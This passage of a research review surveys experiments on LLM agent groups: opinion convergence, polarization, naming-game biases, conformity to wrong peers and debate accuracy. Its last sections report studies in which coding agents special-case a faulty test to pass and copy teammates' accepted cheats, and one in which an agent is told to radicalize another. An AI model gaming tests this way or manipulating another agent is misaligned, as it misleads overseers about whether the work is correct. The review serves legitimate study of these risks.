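With separate weights, the model predicted the agents' next votes with 75 to 86% accuracy, on a measure where assuming that nobody changes their vote scores 50%. It also worked on types of network that El and colleagues had not used to fit it, and on a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Individual groups are harder to forecast, because repeats with identical agents, questions and networks often ended differently. El and colleagues therefore judged the model by how well it reproduced the overall mix of outcomes.

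The fitted model also explains why the agents don't stay indifferent. Social influence was strong enough, relative to the randomness in the votes, that a few agents leaning the same way would draw in others, whose votes then reinforced that leaning. The majority force in De Marzo's experiments has a similar threshold.

On mathematics questions, where groups became more accurate as they talked, the fitted weights were also higher for correct friends than for mistaken ones. For GPT-4o-mini, the weights were 3.22 and 2.91, respectively. El and colleagues take this as evidence that agents with the correct answer are more persuasive. However, a similar gap would appear if each agent simply became more likely to find the answer each time it reconsidered. The fitted model could then attribute part of this improvement to the neighbours who were right, even though they did not cause it.

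On political statements, El and colleagues' groups drifted to the right with three of the four models, whereas Piao and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 drift to the left. These results may not conflict, since the models and prompts differed. But El and colleagues' agents could only agree or disagree with statements such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". If many of the statements were conservative, a general tendency to agree, like the one in the debates about the ship, would look like a move to the right. Running the same groups on reversed statements would show whether they had actually moved to the right.

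### Do agents average their views or return to the model's own?

When a group of agents converges, the agents may have combined their opinions, or each may have gone back to what the model would have said anyway. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) offers a way to tell these apart, which is to start several groups at different average opinions and plot each group's final average against its starting average. If agents average their views, a group that starts 10 points higher also ends 10 points higher, so the slope is 1. If they return to the model's own view, all groups end in the same place and the slope is 0.

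In-between cases follow from a short calculation. Suppose an agent's new opinion gives weight γ to its neighbours, weight η to the model's own view *p*, and the remaining weight to the agent's starting opinion. If influence is balanced, so that everyone has the same total influence on others, exchanging opinions with neighbours doesn't change the group's average. When the group settles, its average *m* must therefore satisfy:

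m = γm + (1 − γ − η)m₀ + ηp

where m₀ is the starting average. Solving for *m* gives:

m = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp, with κ = η / (1 − γ)

The slope is 1 − κ. For example, if γ is 0.4 and η is 0.3, then κ is 0.5. If the model's own view is 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, groups that start at 30 and 70 end at 20 and 40, so half of their initial difference remains.

Yang applied the test to six claims with four frontier models. On debatable topics such as remote work and nuclear power, groups running on all four models settled almost exactly on the average of their starting views. On settled facts, the models differed. Groups running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 abandoned the claim that the Earth is flat, ending about 46 points below their starting average, while groups running on Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at theirs. Chuang and colleagues had attributed agents' consensus to a built-in bias towards accuracy.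 Yang argues that they mixed up two processes, because such a bias explains agreement on settled facts but not on debatable questions.

Opinions about a flat Earth might only be able to go down, so Yang also used facts with answers in the middle of the scale. Groups running on Qwen3.7 Max all ended near 71% for the share of the Earth's surface covered by water, whether they started at 15 or 90. Yang calls such a consensus an artifact. It helps anyone who wants the right answer, but it isn't evidence that the agents influenced one another.

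The test seems to contradict Yazici and colleagues, whose agents mostly ignored their starting points even on debatable topics, including remote work. The two studies used different models, and Yang's agents exchanged numbers for a few rounds, while Yazici's exchanged text for 80. The number of rounds could matter a great deal. In Yang's formula, agents stay attached to their starting opinions, but in free-text discussions, Yang found that the Claude and GPT agents held on to their most recent opinion instead, which lets small drifts add up. If an agent moves 2% of the remaining distance towards the model's own view each round, about 90% (0.98⁵) of the initial difference between groups is left after five rounds, but only about 20% (0.98⁸⁰) after 80. A slope of 1 in a short test therefore doesn't guarantee that a long-running group will still reflect its members' initial views.

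### What keeps two camps apart

Yang also tested whether agents split without being told to. In all five models he tried, an agent with a strong opinion didn't move further away from a hostile neighbour. He then set up two communities at opposite ends of the scale. With ordinary prompts, the gap between them shrank to 38–55% of its original size. When the prompts told agents to favour information that confirmed their views, the agents stayed where they were and the gap remained about the same.

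Frozen camps can also occur without such an instruction. In free-text discussions among six agents that started far apart, the agents in Claude and GPT groups converged to within about 5 points of each other on a 100-point scale, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups ended with a spread of 59 to 76 points. Tests with a single neighbour would have predicted the opposite for DeepSeek and Claude, because DeepSeek responded most to one neighbour's number and Claude least. A better predictor was how far an agent moved when a whole group argued against it. Across 16 models, this distance had a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread, meaning that groups whose agents moved further tended to end closer together.

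Dhayalkar disputes the claim that language models never move away from a peer's opinion. In his one-to-one exchanges, when the two opinions were at least 30 points apart, 5 to 24% of updates moved away from the peer's. But this count doesn't allow for changes that would have happened without the peer. Suppose an agent at 50% would go up to 60% if asked again. If it hears a peer say 20% and goes to 55%, the change counts as moving away, although the peer made the increase smaller. His models were also much smaller than Yang's. Weaker models may still show some repulsion, but there is little evidence of it in current ones.

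Stubborn agents also cause lasting disagreement. In Dhayalkar's large simulations, fixing the opinions of 10% of the agents cut the share of runs that reached consensus from 91% to 17% for one model. Opinions stayed scattered rather than forming more opposed camps.

The personality descriptions given to agents can affect whether they converge or split into camps, even when their political starting point is the same. Bin Tareaf ran 991 simulations, most with 100 agents that posted, replied and chose whom to follow on a simulated platform. He varied the agents' "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Raising any of the first four led most agents running on his main model, Llama 3.1 8B, to settle on the same side. Opinion on gun control ended at 98 to 2 in one typical run with highly agreeable agents, and at 51 to 49, with two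 distinct camps, in a run with highly neurotic agents.

Bin Tareaf also varied how much the agents differed from one another. Groups with more varied personalities held a wider range of opinions but were less segregated, because agents on different sides talked to each other more. Groups of similar agents mostly became echo chambers with a single opinion. Whether variety appears to divide a group therefore depends on whether a study measures the spread of opinions or who talks to whom. Some effects also depended on other traits. More openness increased polarization when agents were disagreeable and reduced it when they were agreeable.

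Partner choice and persona instructions are the best-supported causes of camps. Labelling a contact as unfriendly has much less effect, at least when no hostile messages accompany the label. These simulations don't show how the causes combine. Bin Tareaf's agents could follow and unfollow others and saw a feed that favoured similar opinions, yet most of his groups leaned heavily to one side, so freedom to choose partners is not always enough to create two camps. It would help to run Piao and colleagues' simulation on current models, with and without partner choice, and with a prompt that doesn't ask neutral agents to make up their minds.

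### Can simulated groups stand in for people?

Piao and colleagues suggest that researchers could use their simulation to try out ways of reducing political polarization before testing them on people. They point out that the agents, like people, prefer like-minded company, and that hearing from moderate opponents changes their opinions only slightly. According to Frontier, in the published version they call the intervention results hypothesis-generating and say that the match with human behavior still needs validation. El and colleagues likewise treat any resemblance between their agents and people as a hypothesis.

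This caution is justified, because similar designs can produce either camps or consensus. If changing the model or a few sentences of the prompt can switch the outcome, a simulation's resemblance to American politics is weak evidence that it works the same way. Piao and colleagues' camps matched the real balance between left and right only after the researchers added a step in which agents checked themselves for consistency. Human psychology inspired that step, but the researchers already knew what result would look realistic.

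The models were also presumably trained on a great deal of text about echo chambers and polarization. In work that Yang cites, Barrie and Törnberg argue that researchers cannot distinguish apparently emergent behavior among agents from such prior knowledge. Bin Tareaf cites a review by Larooij and Törnberg, which finds that researchers often judge simulations by how believable the conversations look. He also cites Zhou and colleagues, who found that some reported group effects disappear or reverse when the experiment follows basic design rules. One of his own controls, in which every group also gave opinions on a neutral topic, revealed a similar problem in one of his measures, which partly reflected how strongly a model tends to answer any question.

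The size of the changes is another reason for doubt. In the human experiments, discussion usually moved people only a small way along the scale, whereas Bin Tareaf's agreeable agents moved almost unanimously to one side in thirty rounds. A simulation that exaggerates influence this much could still get the direction of an effect right, but a platform can't use it to judge whether the effect is large enough to matter.

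A convincing test would fix the model and prompts in advance and predict the results of an unpublished human experiment, including how far opinions move. It should be repeated with several models, because a prediction that changes with the model reflects the choice of model more than human behavior.

These studies can show how agents behave even if people behave differently. However, most of the agents were told to act as people with opinions on public issues. Agents that review code or plan deliveries have different instructions, usually cannot choose who they work with, and can often check who is right, so they may have less reason to form camps.

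## Does interaction strengthen leanings that agents already share?

Majority voting exaggerates a leaning even if no member influences another, as in the earlier example with three people, and the effect grows with the size of the group. Suppose 101 agents vote separately on a yes-or-no question, and each votes yes with probability 55%. The probability that yes wins is:

Σ C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101, which is about 0.84

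If 1,001 agents vote without interacting, and each has a 55% chance of voting yes, the majority will vote yes 99.9% of the time, even though 45% of the agents still vote no on average. To show that interaction strengthens a leaning, researchers need to find that agents change their own choices, or that the group's decision is more one-sided than a count of their separate votes would be.

In De Marzo's formula for agents that can see how everyone else votes, conformity can amplify a small shared bias. With a majority force β of 2 and a bias h of 0.1, an agent that sees an even split chooses the favoured option 60% of the time. Without interaction, support would stay at 60%. If all the agents repeatedly look at the new split and choose again, support rises to 77%, then 93%, then 98%, and settles near 99%.

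Conformity can also hold a group on the side its members lean against, as the Gemma groups showed. With the same numbers, a group that starts with 10% support for the favoured option ends with about 3.5%. Only a bias above roughly 0.27 would always pull the group back to the favoured option. De Marzo and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B groups can get stuck on the disfavoured side for more than 60% of the opinion pairs they tested, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. So when every agent sees the whole group, interaction strengthens whichever view leads early, and that view is usually the shared leaning only if the group starts out fairly balanced.

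### The naming game

Agents often see only the few others they deal with. Researchers study this case with the naming game, in which a population has to settle on a word without a leader or a vote. Each turn has four steps:

1. The software picks two agents at random and shows both the same words, in random order.
2. Each agent chooses a word without knowing the other's choice.
3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
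4. Each agent's memory records both words, the result and its score. It holds only the last five encounters.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents and ten letters as the "words". The prompt does not mention a wider population, so an agent has a reason to match its current partner but none to seek general agreement. Groups running on each of the four models they tried still came to use a single letter, and so did groups of up to 200 agents.

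Some letters won much more often than others, even though all were equally useful. Sometimes this was because individual agents already favoured a letter. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A first, and their groups always settled on A. But groups also favoured some letters when individual agents had no favourite.

To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 70B agent with an empty memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is close enough to half to be chance. After one encounter, agents nearly always kept a letter that had matched and switched if it hadn't, and the two letters were still about even. After two encounters they were not:

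| The agent's first two encounters | Chooses M next | Chooses Q next, if Q and M are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Played M and met Q, then played Q and met M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q and met M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Played Q and met M, then matched on M | 100% | 99.6% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same number in both columns. Averaged over these eight histories, the probability of choosing M is 56.3%. M therefore appears in more matches, and because agents keep letters that have matched, its small advantage grows until everyone uses M.

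Calling these agents unbiased is a little misleading, because they were neutral only when their memories were empty. Ashery and colleagues tested a single agent with different memories and found that the model already reacted unevenly to mixed experiences. Interacting in a group put agents in situations where this existing bias shows.

The favoured letter is also harder to dislodge. Ashery and colleagues let each group settle on a letter, then added agents committed to the other one. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the group's choice ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, and was larger when the group had settled on the favoured letter. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

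### Biases amplified, created and reversed

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) repeated the game but replaced the letters, which carry little social meaning, with eleven pairs of socially meaningful words, such as "man" and "woman". They also varied group size. They used Phi-4, GPT-4o, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

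Running thousands of live agents would have been too expensive, so Flint and colleagues simulated them. With two words to choose from, an encounter has four possible outcomes, so a memory of up to five encounters has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible contents. They recorded each model's probability of choosing either word for each possible memory, then simulated agents that drew their choices from these probabilities. The simulations closely agreed with live runs.

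They compared an agent's very first choice with the word on which groups of 24 settled, and found three kinds of result. Llama and GPT-4o each showed all three:

- *An existing bias grew.* Agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups settled on "Mexican" more often than the first choices would suggest.
- *A new bias appeared.* Agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
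- *The bias reversed.* Agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but their groups favoured "gay".

At this size, Llama groups almost always settled on the same word of a pair, while GPT-4o groups only mildly favoured one word. Single agents on all four models had nearly the same tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her", while Llama and GPT-4o groups converged on "his".

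Larger groups were more predictable for every model and word pair. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose to practically 100%:

| Agents in the group | Runs that end on "African" | Typical chance deviation from an even split in the first choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 29 points |
| 10 | 72.0% | 16 points |
| 100 | 98.1% | 5 points |
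| 1,000 | 100% | 1.6 points |

The last column, which is 50 divided by the square root of the group's size, helps to explain the trend. In a group of three, one or two lucky matches can fill most of the memories, and the group settles on whichever word got ahead. In a group of 1,000, luck in different pairs mostly cancels out, so the small, steady pull from how agents react to mixed experiences has time to decide the outcome. Separate votes also become more predictable in larger groups, but only if the voters lean one way. A thousand neutral agents voting separately would be equally likely to choose either word.

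The same reasoning explains why Llama agents favour different words in small and large groups. The agents prefer "straight" at first, and small groups follow that preference because early choices decide the outcome. In groups of six or more, the agents' reactions to their encounters matter more, and these favour "gay". Someone who tested one agent or a group of four would therefore predict the wrong word for a group of twenty.

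Flint and colleagues also described an infinitely large group, in which chance plays no part. If xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting one with memory j, then:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term counts agents whose memory changes from k to something else, and the second counts those whose memory changes to k. Agreement on either word is an equilibrium, but for most pairs, agreement on the less favoured word is either unstable, so a few deviations destroy it, or stable but never reached by a group that starts with empty memories. For the pair "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable among Llama agents, and large groups indeed never agreed.

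The group size needed to make a choice certain varies enormously. Two Llama agents are enough when the options are "short" and "tall", but Qwen groups choosing between "Black" and "White" need about 10,000. A safety test with a few dozen agents could therefore miss a bias that appears in a deployment of thousands.

Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" in their title to mean a gap between what single agents prefer and what the group chooses, and they state that it does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values. A group that settles on "gay" in a matching game has not expressed a view about anyone, and a group that overcame its members' prejudice would also count as misaligned under this definition. The setting is narrow because each population ran on one model, any two agents could meet, and the agents exchanged single words. When Flint and colleagues let agents add short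 reasons, new biases still appeared and still grew with the size of the group, but they have yet to establish whether reversals also occur.

### Pushing an agent further in its own direction

A matching game can't show whether an agent comes to hold a view more strongly, because the agent can only switch words. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied strength of belief through conversations between two agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. One agent, the target, played one of 3,309 personas, each based on a respondent to a large American survey. The other, the influencer, had instructions to make the target more extreme.

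The influencer first identified a belief the target cared about, such as that money troubles at home affect a person deeply. The target also picked a belief it considered unimportant from a list that included "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches". In separate 30-turn conversations, the influencer then tried to influence the target on one belief or the other. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was, how much more warmly it felt towards supporters than opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept violent protest or go to war for the belief. They kept the target's answers out of the conversation.

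In control conversations, the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally. Seckin and colleagues then calculated:

Δ = (important belief, pushed − neutral) − (unimportant belief, pushed − neutral)

If pushing added ten hours a week to the time an agent would give to an important belief and four hours to the time it would give to an unimportant one, Δ would be six. Pushing worked on both kinds of belief, but Δ was positive on all six measures, so reinforcing what an agent already believed was more effective than getting it to care about something new. Two other open models gave similar results.

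Part of this difference may come from the topics. It is easier to argue for sacrifices over a family's finances than over beaches, however much the agent cared beforehand. A better comparison would push the same belief on some personas that care about the topic and others that don't.

The effect also spread to related beliefs, while the unimportant belief stayed fairly stable. Seckin and colleagues take this as a sign that the beliefs are connected, and not just that questionnaire scores rose. However, some of the related beliefs nearly repeated the original. For example, one target valued time outdoors for body and mind, and its related belief was that fresh air and hard work clear both.

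The experiment shows that a determined influencer can radicalize a small model playing a persona, but not that two like-minded agents would radicalize each other without being told to. The answers about war also changed when the question was worded differently.

### Moral judgements in small groups

Agents can also shift their views in discussions where no agent is assigned to influence the others. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable it is to harm one person for the good of many. Each model answered alone, and then two or three copies of it discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree.

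When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion. The odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of about 1.8 on average and about 5 for Gemma 3. GPT-4.1 shifted clearly only in groups of three. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, did not change significantly.

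Human groups shift the same way, but apparently for a different reason. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research that attributes the human shift to greater attention to consequences. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when the benefit was large, while QwQ groups favoured the greatest total benefit whether or not achieving it broke a rule.

These shifts are more like those of the mock juries that raised damages than like group polarization. Under group polarization, a group that mildly opposed the harm would come to oppose it more strongly. A shift towards accepting harm, whatever the starting point, is a drift in one direction, like the political drift El and colleagues saw. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the shift came from hearing others, because the groups had six rounds to go over a dilemma, which could itself have changed their answers.

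The discussion procedure also substantially affected models' verdicts in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), where GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash jointly assigned blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from an online forum.

### How closely does this match human group polarization?

The most direct test copies Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment on French students. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents starting opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3. If the agents behaved like the students, discussion should have raised their average opinion above its starting value of 1.5.

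The average fell by 0.09. Results across the 24 combinations of model and wording had a standard deviation of 0.56, so the average change is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. A rise of 0.3, which the students showed for de Gaulle, is therefore unlikely. In 21 of the 24 runs the final average was between 1 and 2, which suggests the agents simply compromised. Telling them to say what they really thought made the discussions two and a half times as long but no more polarizing. Instructing them to be open to new arguments raised the average by 0.19, which could be chance.

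Llama 3 agents compromised even when nearly all of them started at one extreme. Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, had 18 agents discuss in pairs how much funding a project should get. In one condition, 16 started by wanting full funding, one wanted partial funding and one wanted none. After 90 rounds, 93% of the Llama 3 agents supported partial funding, compared with 66% when agents could remember their past opinions. Pairs that already agreed kept their opinion, which the averaging rule predicts but the theory of social comparison does not. Mistral agents mostly ended up declining to name an amount instead of compromising.

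Newer models also tend to moderate each other. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars, with opinions on a scale from −1 to +1. Disagreement shrank with all six models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and no group that started out neutral became polarized.

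They also had agents answer the questionnaire for 20 rounds without discussion. The standard deviation of opinions rose from 0.47 to 0.60 among GPT-4.1 agents and fell to 0.14 among Claude Opus 5 agents. The GPT-4.1 result gives some support to the idea that repeating a view makes it more extreme, as Brauer and colleagues found in people, but the Claude Opus 5 result is the opposite.

One result does look like human polarization. When the personas were firmly committed to one side or the other, the GPT-4.1 agents in favour of subsidies moved from an average of +0.67 to +0.91. GPT-4.1 was also the only model whose agents moved further apart when they were given group labels and told to give their own group more weight. But these agents can become more extreme without any discussion, so their peers may not be the cause.

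Simulated groups can still help predict other things about people. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), Zhu, Hu and colleagues repeated foreign-policy experiments with groups of GPT-4o agents. Changing a scenario, for example by describing an outcome as lives lost instead of lives saved, moved human and simulated groups in the same direction in five of six comparisons. These comparisons test how groups react to a scenario, not whether discussion makes them more extreme.

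Agents therefore reproduce human group polarization poorly. People who share a leaning usually move a little further in that direction, while agents mostly converge toward the middle of their starting positions. In the naming game and De Marzo's experiments, however, agents often become unanimous, a far larger effect than discussion has on people.

The range of available answers may explain much of this contrast. An agent answering on a scale can compromise by choosing a point in between, but an agent with only two options has to join one side, and even a slight shared leaning can decide which. If this is right, a group of agents deciding whether to approve a loan would amplify a shared leaning, but the same group setting the size of the loan would not. Researchers could test this by giving identical groups the same question in both forms.

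## Do errors and rule-breaking pass from agent to agent?

In the naming game, no word was better than another, so it hardly mattered which one a group settled on. The choice matters much more when one answer is wrong or one way of finishing a job is forbidden. Agents that read each other's work can pick up mistakes and cheating from it, but also corrections.

### When wrong peers win

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model first answered questions alone. For the questions it got right, the researchers then told it that other models had given a particular wrong answer, and asked again. This is how often the models switched to that wrong answer:

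| What the peers answered | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers, all wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping, but guessing does not explain all of them. Of the answers that a model kept when one peer disagreed, it abandoned 14.7% in general knowledge and 34.4% in science when four peers disagreed.

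Models adopted their peers' answers most often where they were least able to check the answer. Across the 57 subjects of the general knowledge test, conformity rose as accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.92), while model size made no difference. Peers that sounded certain were less persuasive than peers that simply stated their answer, and giving a one-line reason made peers slightly more persuasive.

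As the table shows, one correct peer protects some answers when the other peers are wrong. A dissenter who gives a different wrong answer hardly helps, so the protection comes from hearing the right answer rather than from seeing the group disagree. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that agents in live discussions were most likely to drop a correct answer when no peer shared it.

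### When discussion corrects more than it corrupts

Peers who are always wrong reveal only the harm that discussion can do. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, counted harm and benefit together in debates among three copies of one model. A "collapse" turns a correct majority into a wrong one, and a "correction" does the reverse. Let A be the share of questions that the initial majority gets right, c the share of correct majorities that collapse, and k the share of wrong majorities that discussion corrects. Then:

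change in accuracy = (1 − A) × k − A × c

Before discussion, the majority answer in groups of GLM-4.6 agents was correct on 152 of 200 questions. Discussion corrected 5 of the 48 wrong majorities (10.4%) and overturned 6 of the 152 correct ones (3.9%), so accuracy fell by half a percentage point. A group that is right 76% of the time has about three correct answers for every wrong one, so discussion improves its accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than about three times the rate at which it overturns correct ones.

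Less accurate groups have more to gain from debate. In 6,525 debates among small open models, which mostly got about half the questions right at first, Li and colleagues counted 251 collapses and 804 corrections. Keeping every initial answer would have lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. Doing so would be worthwhile only if a collapse did more than 3.2 times as much damage as a missed correction.

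Correction also depends on peers having the right answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o agents four peers and controlled how many were right. The agents answered correctly 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In natural groups of five, about half of the agents that were wrong and stayed wrong when they reconsidered alone had no correct peer.

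Agents respond to whether an answer is correct as well as to how many peers support it. Hao and colleagues compared situations in which equally many peers supported the agent's own answer. After reading their peers' reasoning, agents with a wrong answer adopted a correct one 40% of the time, if one was available, while agents with a correct answer adopted a wrong one 32% of the time. A wrong majority can easily outweigh this advantage for correct answers.

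Much of the improvement occurs without peers. On questions that divided the group, 37% of Hao and colleagues' agents changed their answer when asked to reconsider alone. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 77.35% of the time whether agents reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning, but reading each other's reasoning used 57% more text. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, likewise found that debate among small models was no more accurate than separate self-correction.

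Li and colleagues found that debate was 1.4 to 4.8 points more accurate than private revision. Most of that advantage disappeared once they gave partial credit for ties, which are common when agents don't talk to each other.

### Why agreement after discussion proves little

Discussion makes agents give the same wrong answer more often, even when it leaves accuracy unchanged. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model either debate or reconsider separately for the same number of rounds. With each of three models, debate improved accuracy over the initial vote by at most about one percentage point. But the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher after debate than after separate reconsideration.

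They expressed this loss of independence as an effective number of voters. If ρ is the correlation between agents being right or wrong on the same questions, then three agents are worth:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Three agents count as three voters if they are uncorrelated, but as only one if their correlation is 1, because the second and third then add nothing. After twelve rounds on questions that had initially divided them, three debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had reconsidered separately. A developer who treats unanimity as a sign of correctness should therefore count the votes before the agents talk to each other.

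The reasons an agent writes down can also give a misleading picture of how it changed its mind. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Of the answers that changed during debate, 49 to 65% had already changed before the agent wrote any reasoning of its own, compared with 13 to 35% when agents reconsidered alone.

Batra and colleagues' agents sensibly gave more weight to a peer's stated track record than to its professional status. But groups often fail to use information about their members. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams compromised instead of deferring to their best member, and fell 6.3 to 41.1% short of that member's performance even when told who the expert was.

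Telling agents to stand firm is not a good remedy. Hussain and Nielbo tried five instructions meant to reduce conformity, and whenever one made models more resistant to wrong peers, it also made them less open to correct ones. The most effective instruction helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on general knowledge questions, but made them accept 15.3 points fewer corrections.

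Asking models to work through the question first did better, but only where they could derive the answer. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, models then kept more correct answers (up from 70.7% to 77.9%) and accepted more corrections (up from 62.9% to 72.5%). In subjects that depend on recall, neither rate changed much. An independent way to check answers is thus a group's best protection from error. Lee, Yun and colleagues report in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* that a related method, in which each agent evaluates and filters incoming messages before revising its answer, suppresses the influence of unreliable agents.

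### Cheating in teams of programming agents

An agent may copy a wrong answer because it believes it, but one that copies a forbidden shortcut usually has the rule against it in its own instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how agents copy forbidden shortcuts in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that Vaid committed to each design and analysis before collecting the data.

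Each agent had to write a short program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong result, so a correct program would fail it. An agent could pass every test only by making its program treat that one as a special case, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit the correct program and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents, who could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software marked code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

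The rise from 7% to 94% overstates the influence of teammates, because the instructions differed too. The team instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. A problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably also tempts its teammates, which would make the gap between 94% and 4% look larger than the effect of seeing the cheat. Vaid avoided both difficulties in a later experiment by writing the record in advance and varying only the number of accepted cheats:

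| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, and most of it comes from a single cheat. Cheating among these agents is close to what Centola and Macy call a simple contagion, which needs no reinforcement from a second source. Cheating also passed between neighbours in networks of 256 agents.

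Claude Opus 5.5 never copied. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which teammates had a much smaller average effect. The researchers placed 1,260 agents from seven models in teams with a scripted colleague. When the colleague was silent, 62.9% of agents cheated. The rate was 66.2% when the colleague said that it had cheated and that everyone did so, and 55.7% when it said that it had reported the problem honestly.

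The average is small partly because most models had little room to change. Neither Claude model ever cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did and usually had the forbidden code in place before the colleague spoke. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78.3% of cases with a silent colleague, 98.3% after the confession and 45.0% after the honest message, so honest examples can evidently spread too.

The designs also differed in ways that probably matter. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, the agent's colleague only described its cheat, whereas Vaid's agents could read working code. Vaid also explicitly forbade special-casing a test. Ozer and colleagues told agents not to modify the test file but did not explicitly forbid special-casing, so some of the cheating in their experiment may reflect a loose instruction more than a willingness to break rules.

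### Permission or method?

Vaid considers two reasons why agents copy a cheat. An accepted cheat may show agents that the system tolerates cheating, or it may show them code that passes when every honest attempt fails.

The best evidence that agents copy cheating because it seems permitted comes from experiments that kept the cheat the same and varied only whether the record marked it as accepted, marked it as rejected, or left it unlabeled. Agents copied it much more often when it was marked as accepted than in the other two cases. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. Agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying.

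Most agents copied the cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, so permission cannot be the whole explanation. They were also far more likely to copy a cheat written by another agent (48 of 84) than one written by the experimenters (11 of 84). The record marked both as accepted, so the code itself matters too. But agents don't need an example to cheat. Of 68 lone agents told only that passing code is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such statement.

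Changing the label also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of permission. An agent that sees "accepted" learns both that the cheat is tolerated and that it works. The audit line withdraws the approval but adds a threat of punishment. The statement that passing code is accepted only defines success and doesn't permit anything.

Pressure to succeed may also cause agents to cheat. When agents saw a record of six honest teammates failing, 14% of the agents cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The record of failures contained no cheating and no sign of approval for it.

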